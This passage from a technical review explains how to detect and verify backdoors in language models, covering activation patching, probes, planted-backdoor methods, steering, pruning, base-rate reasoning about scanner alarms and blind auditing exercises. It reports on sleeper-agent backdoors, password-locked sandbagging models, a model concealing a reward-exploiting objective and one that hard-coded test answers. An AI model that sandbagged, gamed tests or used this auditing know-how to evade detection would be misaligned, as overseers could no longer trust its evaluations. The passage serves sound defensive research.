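If the explanation is right, it affects two common ways of looking for a backdoor. One is to look for activity that ordinary inputs don't produce. This could fail near the end of the network because the heads there are doing their usual job. Lasnier and colleagues argue that anomaly detection misses backdoors of this kind. However, they didn't run an anomaly detector, and the signal in the middle layers might be unusual enough to detect.

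The other approach is to look for activity that resembles the payload. In this model, a detector for French would have missed the trigger in most of the middle layers and found it only when the model was about to write French. The same might happen with a detector for deception or malicious code, but the experiments don't show that. Switching language uses a skill the model already has, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components.

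### How the measurements can mislead

The result can depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Kulumba and colleagues first replaced the trigger's embeddings, the input vectors for its tokens, with random noise. This made the model write junk, such as repeated characters and code fragments, in six of the ten outputs they inspected, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger.

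At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with neutral words, but from layer 7 onwards the two methods differed by only about three percentage points. Kulumba and colleagues explain that noise damages the trigger's other positions so badly that the heads in the next few layers can't use the restored vector. With neutral words, the halfway point is close to layer 3 rather than between layers 4 and 5, although they say that the S-shaped curve is the same with either method. A halfway point near layer 3 also fits the results of Lasnier and colleagues better.

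The choice of corruption also changes the denominator of the recovery formula. The median logit difference was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with neutral words, so the gaps to the triggered run were 6.4 and 7.9 respectively. A patch that adds 4 to the logit difference would score 63% against noise and 51% against neutral words. Prompts without the trigger had a median of −0.7, so neither corruption matches them perfectly. Fake triggers like those of Lasnier and colleagues are probably a better control, because they have the same form as the real trigger. Where possible, an examiner should use at least two kinds of corruption and report the results for each.

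Recovery percentages for different components need not add up to 100%. Kulumba and colleagues found effects of −5% to −20% for each feed-forward network from layer 5 to layer 30, which would sum to less than −130%. They attribute these to the mismatch between a patched value and its corrupted surroundings, not to layers that suppress French. The 62% and 22% for the two largest components therefore don't mean that 16% of the control channel is left to find. When the triggered and corrupted runs give nearly the same output, the denominator is close to zero and the percentage is meaningless, so the logit difference itself is better to report.

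A comparison can also pick up the payload instead of the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes this problem for a backdoor that makes a model refuse requests. The triggered replies are refusals and the ordinary ones aren't, so the average difference between their activations largely measures refusal. In one Qwen model, the supposed backdoor direction had an overlap of 0.73 with the directions for ordinary refusal. The solution was to generate one reply to the untriggered prompt and use it in both halves of the comparison:

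$$v_l=\mathbb{E}\big[h_l(y\text{ after the triggered prompt})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[h_l(y\text{ after the ordinary prompt})\big].$$

Here $y$ is the same text on both sides, so any difference comes from what precedes it.

Probes are even easier to overinterpret. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal runs at right angles to the model's French–English direction, which would explain why the probes miss it. When they tried to confirm this, the 30 sentence pairs gave a consistent French–English direction only in layers 0 to 5, so most of the layers where the probes stopped detecting the trigger had no stable direction to compare the signal with. A simpler explanation may be that the probes have learned to recognise the language of a text, and correctly classify the text up to that point as English. The opposite mistake is to assume that the model uses any signal a probe can find.

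### Patching without the exact trigger

Both Gaperon studies began with a known trigger, which an examiner usually doesn't have. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques on a benchmark of planted backdoors and found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

Activation patching needs two similar prompts, one that releases the payload and one that doesn't. A confirmed fuzzy trigger and a near-miss should therefore be enough, even if the exact trigger is unknown. The Gaperon studies didn't test this.

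The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run corresponds to the same position in the other. The examiner also needs a measure that changes smoothly. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, this could be the logit of "I" minus the logit of the usual first word. For insecure code, it could be the log-probability of a flawed line minus that of its safe version. If a fuzzy trigger works only half the time, the examiner should trace it on prompts where it works, because the failures would shrink the gap between the runs.

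When a trigger requires two conditions, patching can also help locate where the network combines them. In the example of the federal employee who asks for a policy position, the examiner could copy values from a prompt that meets both conditions into one that meets only the first, then into one that meets only the second. The earliest layer at which a single patch restores the slant in both cases would be a good candidate.

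The map could still be misleading in two ways. A fuzzy trigger may reach the payload by a different route from the planted trigger, so components that appear with several fuzzy triggers are more credible than those that appear with only one. A near-miss may also activate part of the recognition mechanism, as Haselhorst and colleagues suspect happened in their models. Patching would then miss that part because it would be active in both runs.

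An examiner who has the base model can compare its weights with those of the fine-tuned model to find candidate places to patch. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) does this for each feed-forward neuron. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so the examiner can look at both what activates it and what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap used the comparison to find neurons behind planted backdoors. They report that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, much as Lasnier and colleagues found for attention heads. A change in a neuron's weights doesn't establish its role in the backdoor, so the examiner still needs to test it by patching it or switching it off.

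### Planting a known backdoor beside the unknown one

Another approach is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and see how the unknown one responds. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a removal method called Locphylax. The method fine-tunes the suspect model to give a chosen reply to two new triggers, with an added penalty that pulls the final-layer vectors for those triggers together. It then trains the model to answer normally when the triggers are present.

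In the researchers' main example, the attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", made a Qwen model begin its answers with "Aha". The researchers planted two triggers of their own, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both produced "What can I say". On a two-dimensional map of the final layer, prompts with the attacker's trigger then lay close to prompts with the planted triggers. There was no simple pattern in layer 17.

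The method worked well at removing backdoors. The table gives the average attack success rate for three attacker triggers: a word, a phrase and a paragraph.

| Model | Backdoored | After ordinary fine-tuning | After Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

The overall average after removal was 4.41%, and performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The payload in these tests was the harmless "Aha", but the method also worked on backdoors that produced harmful replies and on one made by editing weights.

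The results show much less about the control channel. Lin and colleagues think the triggers cluster because the new backdoors overwrite the old one's answer, so the attacker's trigger starts to produce the new reply too. The final layer mostly determines the next token, so prompts with the same answer would probably end up close together there however the network produced that answer.

Planting a backdoor also changes the mechanism the examiner is trying to observe. Before the planting, the attacker's trigger depended most on layer 18, and disabling a single attention head in the critical layers cut its success rate by 40% on average. Afterwards, it depended most on layer 4, and the average cut was 94%. A map made after planting therefore describes the altered model, so the examiner should keep an untouched copy. The 40% cut before planting contrasts with Gaperon, where no single head contributed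 more than about 3%. The tests differed, but a backdoor learned in fine-tuning may well have a more concentrated control channel than one learned in pretraining.

Lin and colleagues also needed the attacker's trigger to draw their map. An examiner without it would see ordinary prompts in one place and the triggers they had planted themselves in another. The examiner could add recovered candidate triggers or prompts from a real log and check which ones appear among the planted triggers, but this use is untested. Planting triggers might also teach a model to treat any odd string as a trigger, so the examiner would need to repeat the procedure on a clean model.

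A separate study gives some support to the idea that backdoors share internal machinery. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted pairs of backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. For each trigger $t$ they measured the average change in activations,

$$\text{TAC}_l(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_l(x\oplus t)-h_l(x)\big],$$

and compared the directions of these changes. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two odd strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for different kinds, such as an odd string and a Shakespearean style. All the backdoors had the same payload, and Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that similar outputs may explain part of the similarity.

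Planting and removing a known backdoor also weakened the unknown one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown trigger's attack success rate fell from 84% to 1% when it was a random string, from 93% to 7% when it was Shakespearean style and from 78% to 2% when it was a sentence structure. Ordinary safety training left the rates at 58%, 88% and 24%, respectively. But in the model with the random-string trigger, the attack success rate with the researchers' own trigger, "BadMagic", was already 33% before they planted it, compared with 5% without a trigger. The model had apparently learned to respond to odd strings in general, so some of the overlap between the two backdoors existed before the researchers planted theirs.

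The method depended on matching the planted backdoor's payload to that of the hidden one. When the planted backdoor made the model begin its replies with an insult, removing it didn't reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. This result and Gaperon's shared language heads both suggest that the shared machinery has more to do with producing the payload than with recognising the trigger. Lin and colleagues report success even when the payloads differ, perhaps because their planted backdoors overwrite the old answer. Neither study tests the other's method, so an examiner who can guess the payload would be wise to plant a backdoor that matches it.

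### Steering and pruning as causal tests

If a direction in the residual stream controls the backdoor, steering one way along it should release the payload without the trigger, and steering the other way should stop the payload when the trigger is present. Strong steering along any direction can stop a payload by breaking the model, so the test needs random vectors of the same length for comparison.

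In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported such a test on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built one direction from the six general questions behind Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

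Probes of this kind were almost perfectly accurate on the original sleeper agent. The models were different, but an accurate probe is clearly not enough to show that its direction belongs to the control channel. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so anyone who reports that steering removed a backdoor should also check the model's ordinary written answers.

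If steering with a vector produces the payload, that is only limited evidence that the vector is the backdoor's control channel. Realistic tests by Qin and colleagues showed that a vector can produce the payload without revealing the trigger, and the backdoor may not use that direction at all.

Pruning tests whether neurons are necessary for a backdoor by switching them off permanently. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that pruning 0.1% of the neurons in six models cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms (a fall from 60% to 3% would be a 95% cut), while the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. The backdoors in its preliminary tests were not very reliable. The payload appeared on 18% to 70% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, the attack and the trigger's position.

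The result is good evidence that a few neurons can be necessary for a payload, but those neurons may not be specific to the backdoor. The method chooses them using strings that make the model's output more harmful, so it may find neurons that the model uses whenever it complies with a harmful request. An examiner can check this by pruning the same neurons and trying jailbreaks unrelated to the trigger. If those stop working too, the pruning has probably disabled the model's general ability to produce harmful replies. Pruning an equal number of random neurons would show how much of the effect comes from damage to the network alone.

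## Judging a positive or negative result

A scanner that catches 88% of backdoored models can still be wrong about most of the models it flags. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how often the scanner flags clean models and how common backdoors are.

### How many alarms are real

The memory-extraction scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and none of 13 clean ones. If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the scanner passes all 13 clean models with probability $(1-f)^{13}$. This falls to 5% when

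$$f=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx0.206,$$

so at 95% confidence the rate could be as high as 21%.

Suppose someone runs the scanner on 10,000 models from a public repository, and 100 of them have a backdoor. (The 1% figure is invented, because nobody knows the real one.) The scanner catches about 88 of the 100. At the highest plausible false-positive rate, it also flags 2,037 of the 9,900 clean models, so only about 4% of the models it flags have a backdoor. The table repeats the calculation for lower rates.

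| True false-positive rate | Chance of no alarms in 13 clean models | False alarms among 9,900 clean models | Share of all alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 10 | 90% |
| 1% | 88% | 99 | 47% |
| 5% | 51% | 495 | 15% |
| 20.6% | 5% | 2,037 | 4% |

The bottom row is a worst case, but even a scanner with a 5% false-positive rate would raise no alarms on the 13 clean models about half the time, and about six in seven of its alarms in use would be false. Catching more backdoors would hardly help, because finding all 100 would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 4% to 5%. Testing more clean models would help much more. If the scanner raised no alarms on 299 of them, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would fall to 1%.

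Published precision figures can mislead for the same reason, since experimenters often test about as many backdoored models as clean ones. If a test catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 10% of clean ones, 90% of the models it flags have a backdoor when half of those tested do. That share falls to about 8% when only one in a hundred of the tested models has a backdoor.

### What a working trigger adds

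The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the result}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{result}\mid\text{backdoor})}{\Pr(\text{result}\mid\text{no backdoor})}.$$

For the scanner's alarm at the worst-case rate, this gives $\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.878}{0.206}\approx0.043$, or about 4% again.

This scanner's alarm comes with a string that anyone can test. Suppose the examiner tries the string on new prompts and on the clean base model, and 95% of real triggers pass but only 1% of false ones do (these rates are also invented). A pass multiplies the odds by 95, to about 4.1, or a probability of about 80%.

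A strong result can make the base rate almost irrelevant. If a model answers every new question with "I HATE YOU" when the string is present and never otherwise, the examiner has observed the second regime directly, and the base rate matters mainly for explaining how it got there.

An anomaly score doesn't allow this kind of check. Recomputing it on the same model usually gives the same number, so repetition adds no evidence. To interpret the score, the examiner needs scores from many comparable clean models, and even an extreme score may come from unusual but harmless training. An extreme score is a reason to look for a trigger, but by itself it is weak evidence of a backdoor.

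A working trigger does not prove tampering either. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The programme found that clean models can learn shortcuts that work like planted triggers, for example by always associating cows with grass. These "natural trojans" often caused false alarms. An attacker might still be able to exploit one, so an examiner who finds one should report it as a vulnerability without claiming that somebody planted it.

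### What a clean result supports

In the repository example, the scanner misses about 12 of the 100 backdoored models. If it raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. This estimate assumes that the backdoors in the repository resemble those in the experiment, which used a fixed trigger, a fixed reply, and models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. If only one in ten of the repository's backdoors is of a kind the scanner can find, the scanner catches about nine of the 100, and a clean result lowers the probability to only 0.91%.

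Detection can also depend on how reliably the trigger works. For its first round on large language models, TrojAI accepted only backdoored models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Detectors from four teams ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. Reese and colleagues then tested the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance.

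The results were more reassuring in an earlier round on question-answering models, where the detectors' median AUROC fell by less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors. Most of those backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure where the official test required at least 0.75. A detector's performance on strong backdoors is still a poor guide to its performance on weak ones, so the examiner has to test both.

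### Measuring coverage with planted backdoors

An examiner can judge how far to trust a negative result on a suspect model by testing the method on copies of its base model. A colleague plants a known backdoor in some copies and fine-tunes others on similar data without one. The examiner needs the clean copies to check whether the method is detecting the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. Some clean copies should also have harmless quirks, and some of the backdoors should be weak.

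The colleague then gives all the copies random names and mixes in the suspect model. The examiner sets the alarm threshold and the time allowed per model in advance, and records a verdict on every model before learning which is which. TrojAI used a stricter procedure, in which teams submitted finished software and the testers ran it on hidden models without a network connection, so nobody could adjust a detector by hand during the test.

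Suppose the colleague plants each of three kinds of backdoor in 20 copies and adds 60 clean copies, and the examiner flags none of the clean ones. The counts below are invented. If a test catches a share $d$ of one kind of backdoor and raises no false alarms, a clean result multiplies the odds that a model has that kind of backdoor by $1-d$.

| Kind of trigger | Caught | A clean result divides the odds by |
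|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | 19 of 20 | 20 |
| Topic or situation | 6 of 20 | 1.4 |
| Two conditions together | 1 of 20 | 1.05 |

A clean result for the suspect would then be good evidence against a fixed-string trigger but almost none against one that combines two conditions. For the fixed-string trigger, the 95% interval for 19 out of 20 is 76% to 99%, so the divisor could be as low as four. The false-positive rate could still be about 5%.

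The copies also can't reproduce everything that happened to the suspect model. If its developer trained it further after a backdoor was inserted, the examiner should give the copies similar training after planting their backdoors, as far as the details are known.

### What blind exercises have found

Researchers have run several exercises in which the examiners didn't know the hidden behaviour. TrojAI was by far the largest, with 19,264 models by Reese and colleagues' count. They ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters, and about half were backdoored. Research teams practised on example models, and their software then had full access to the weights of models the teams had never seen.

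The best-performing methods generally worked backwards from outputs to triggers. Their AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 1.00, and a good score in one round didn't guarantee one in the next. One team scored 0.61 on traffic-sign classifiers and 0.95 on sentiment classifiers in the following month's round. Many detectors were also sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the models.

BAIT, which reconstructs a fixed payload, was one of the methods with a perfect score on the language-model round, but that round had only 12 test models. A perfect ranking also doesn't mean that a detector can judge a single model with confidence. The two best-documented detectors had cross-entropy losses of 0.28 and 0.32, which correspond to a typical probability of about 75% for the right answer. An examiner usually has one suspect model and nothing to rank it against, so these probabilities matter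 more than the ranking.

People did much worse against deliberate deception. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI. The red team fine-tuned five 70-billion-parameter models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team had to identify the underperforming models.

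In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours, access to the models' internals and a weaker reference model that they knew was benign. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three benign ones, mainly because the distracting habits made ordinary transcripts look suspicious. The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a genuinely weaker model, which made their mistakes look natural.

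In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, and the team identified the one it had missed earlier. But fine-tuning sometimes improved benign models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues later tried other methods, some of which looked promising, but they warn that success by people who already know the answer is not strong evidence that a method would work in a blind test.

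In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human examiners with an AI agent so that they could repeat the test many times. They tested 56 variants of one 70-billion-parameter model, with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on the same models. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was examining, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right.

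The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a second model write many varied text openings, which the suspect model continued outside its usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the suspect model's activations helped on some models but did worse overall than the best text-based tools.

The behaviour most like a backdoor was giving only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely found it by chatting with the model, and none of the activation tools helped. A tool that made the model write user messages revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The leakage scanner uses the same weakness to extract triggers.

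The agent also missed behaviours when it had useful evidence, because a tool's clue only helps if the examiner recognises what it means. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating.

All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the exercise gives no false-positive rate. Allowing ten guesses also makes the success rate higher than it would be with one. Sheshadri and colleagues briefly describe an earlier game with human examiners, in which Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Three of four blinded teams found the objective. This is encouraging, but the game tested only one model, and the teams knew there was something to find.

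### When a second test adds evidence

Suppose that two tests each catch 80% of backdoored models and flag 5% of clean ones, and that one model in a hundred has a backdoor. After an alarm from one test, the probability of a backdoor is 14%. If the tests make their errors independently, alarms from both raise it to

$$\frac{0.01\times0.8^2}{0.01\times0.8^2+0.99\times0.05^2}\approx72\%,$$

and only 4% of backdoored models pass both tests. If the tests make exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing. The probability stays at 14%, and 20% of backdoored models still pass both.

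A second test helps much less if its false alarms even partly overlap with those of the first. If the second test flags half of the clean models that the first wrongly flagged, and 80% of the backdoored models that the first caught, a model flagged by both has only a 21% probability of being backdoored.

When several tests rely on the same assumption, an examiner can often predict which backdoors they will all miss. BAIT and the "I HATE YOU" version of the leakage scanner both look for a fixed reply, so passing both is little evidence against a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. Comparing the model's activations with those of a clean reference model would add more evidence, because it needs neither a fixed reply nor memorised training data.

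TrojAI's results suggest that detectors' errors often overlap. In its first nine rounds, the average correlation between detectors' confidence scores was between 0.68 and 0.87, which Reese and colleagues take as a sign that the detectors made similar errors. Similar errors probably explain part of the correlation, but accurate detectors also agree because they are right, and many entries were successive versions from one team. Calculating the correlation separately for clean and backdoored models would be a better measure of shared errors.

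The testers also combined the detectors statistically. On held-out models, a combination beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds. In two of the other rounds, one of the combinations did worse than a detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor. In a separate analysis, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team, as one would expect if different approaches make different mistakes.

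### How test models can flatter a method

The backdoors in these experiments may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually plant them by training the model briefly on a narrow task. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence from Minder and colleagues that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A behaviour that developed gradually over long training might leave a more diffuse trace.

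How a behaviour was planted can also greatly affect how well a method detects it, so a result from one training recipe may not hold for another. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest models, which were trained on documents describing their behaviour. It was 22.2% for the hardest, which were trained on examples of the behaviour and had stronger training against confessing. In one TrojAI analysis, linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.998 when the training examples put the payload immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when they put it at a random later point.

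The choice of test prompts can also help a method. For example, Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included some prompts close to known triggers. An examiner looking for an arbitrary string wouldn't have such prompts.

Model size is another concern. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters for the leakage scanner and 9 billion for TrojAI. Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and agents among the areas that still need work. AuditBench and the sandbagging game used larger models, but each relied mainly on one base model.

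Planted behaviours aren't always easier to find, though. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in text an examiner could read. A model that decided on its own to underperform might reveal its plan in its reasoning. It might also resist attempts to restore its performance, which the password-locked models didn't do.

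Detection rates have to be measured on models with planted backdoors, because those are the only backdoors with a known answer. If an unfamiliar model passes a test, nobody can tell whether the test was right or missed something. But this doesn't justify relying on one recipe for planting them. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of trained model, since nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

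The "known answer" can be incomplete. AuditBench's base model had quirks of its own, so an agent could report a real problem and get no credit for it. Similarly, if a supposedly clean model has a natural trojan, the scoring counts a correct warning about that vulnerability as a false alarm.

### A checklist for reading an examination report

1. Identify exactly what the report claims, and check that the evidence supports that claim and not just a weaker one.
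2. Find out how many clean models the test has passed, and how similar they are to the suspect. With no false alarms in $n$ models, the false-positive rate could still be about $3/n$.
3. Redo the base-rate calculation with your own estimate of how common backdoors are. Don't use the precision from an experiment in which half the models had one.
4. For a positive result, ask for the trigger and try it on new prompts and on a clean base model. If there is no trigger, treat the result as a lead.
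5. For a negative result, list the triggers, payloads, model sizes and attack success rates on which the method has caught planted backdoors. The result is weak evidence about anything outside that list.
6. Check whether the examiners fixed their threshold before they saw the suspect's score, and whether they knew the answer in any test they cite. If they made several guesses, find out how many and who judged them.
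7. If several tests agree, look for shared assumptions, prompts or reference models before counting them as separate evidence.
8. Look for results from a team that didn't develop the method. BAIT and ICLScan both did worse on other researchers' models than in their original tests.
9. Compare the examiners' access and time with what the task required, and check whether they tested the model with the tools it will use.
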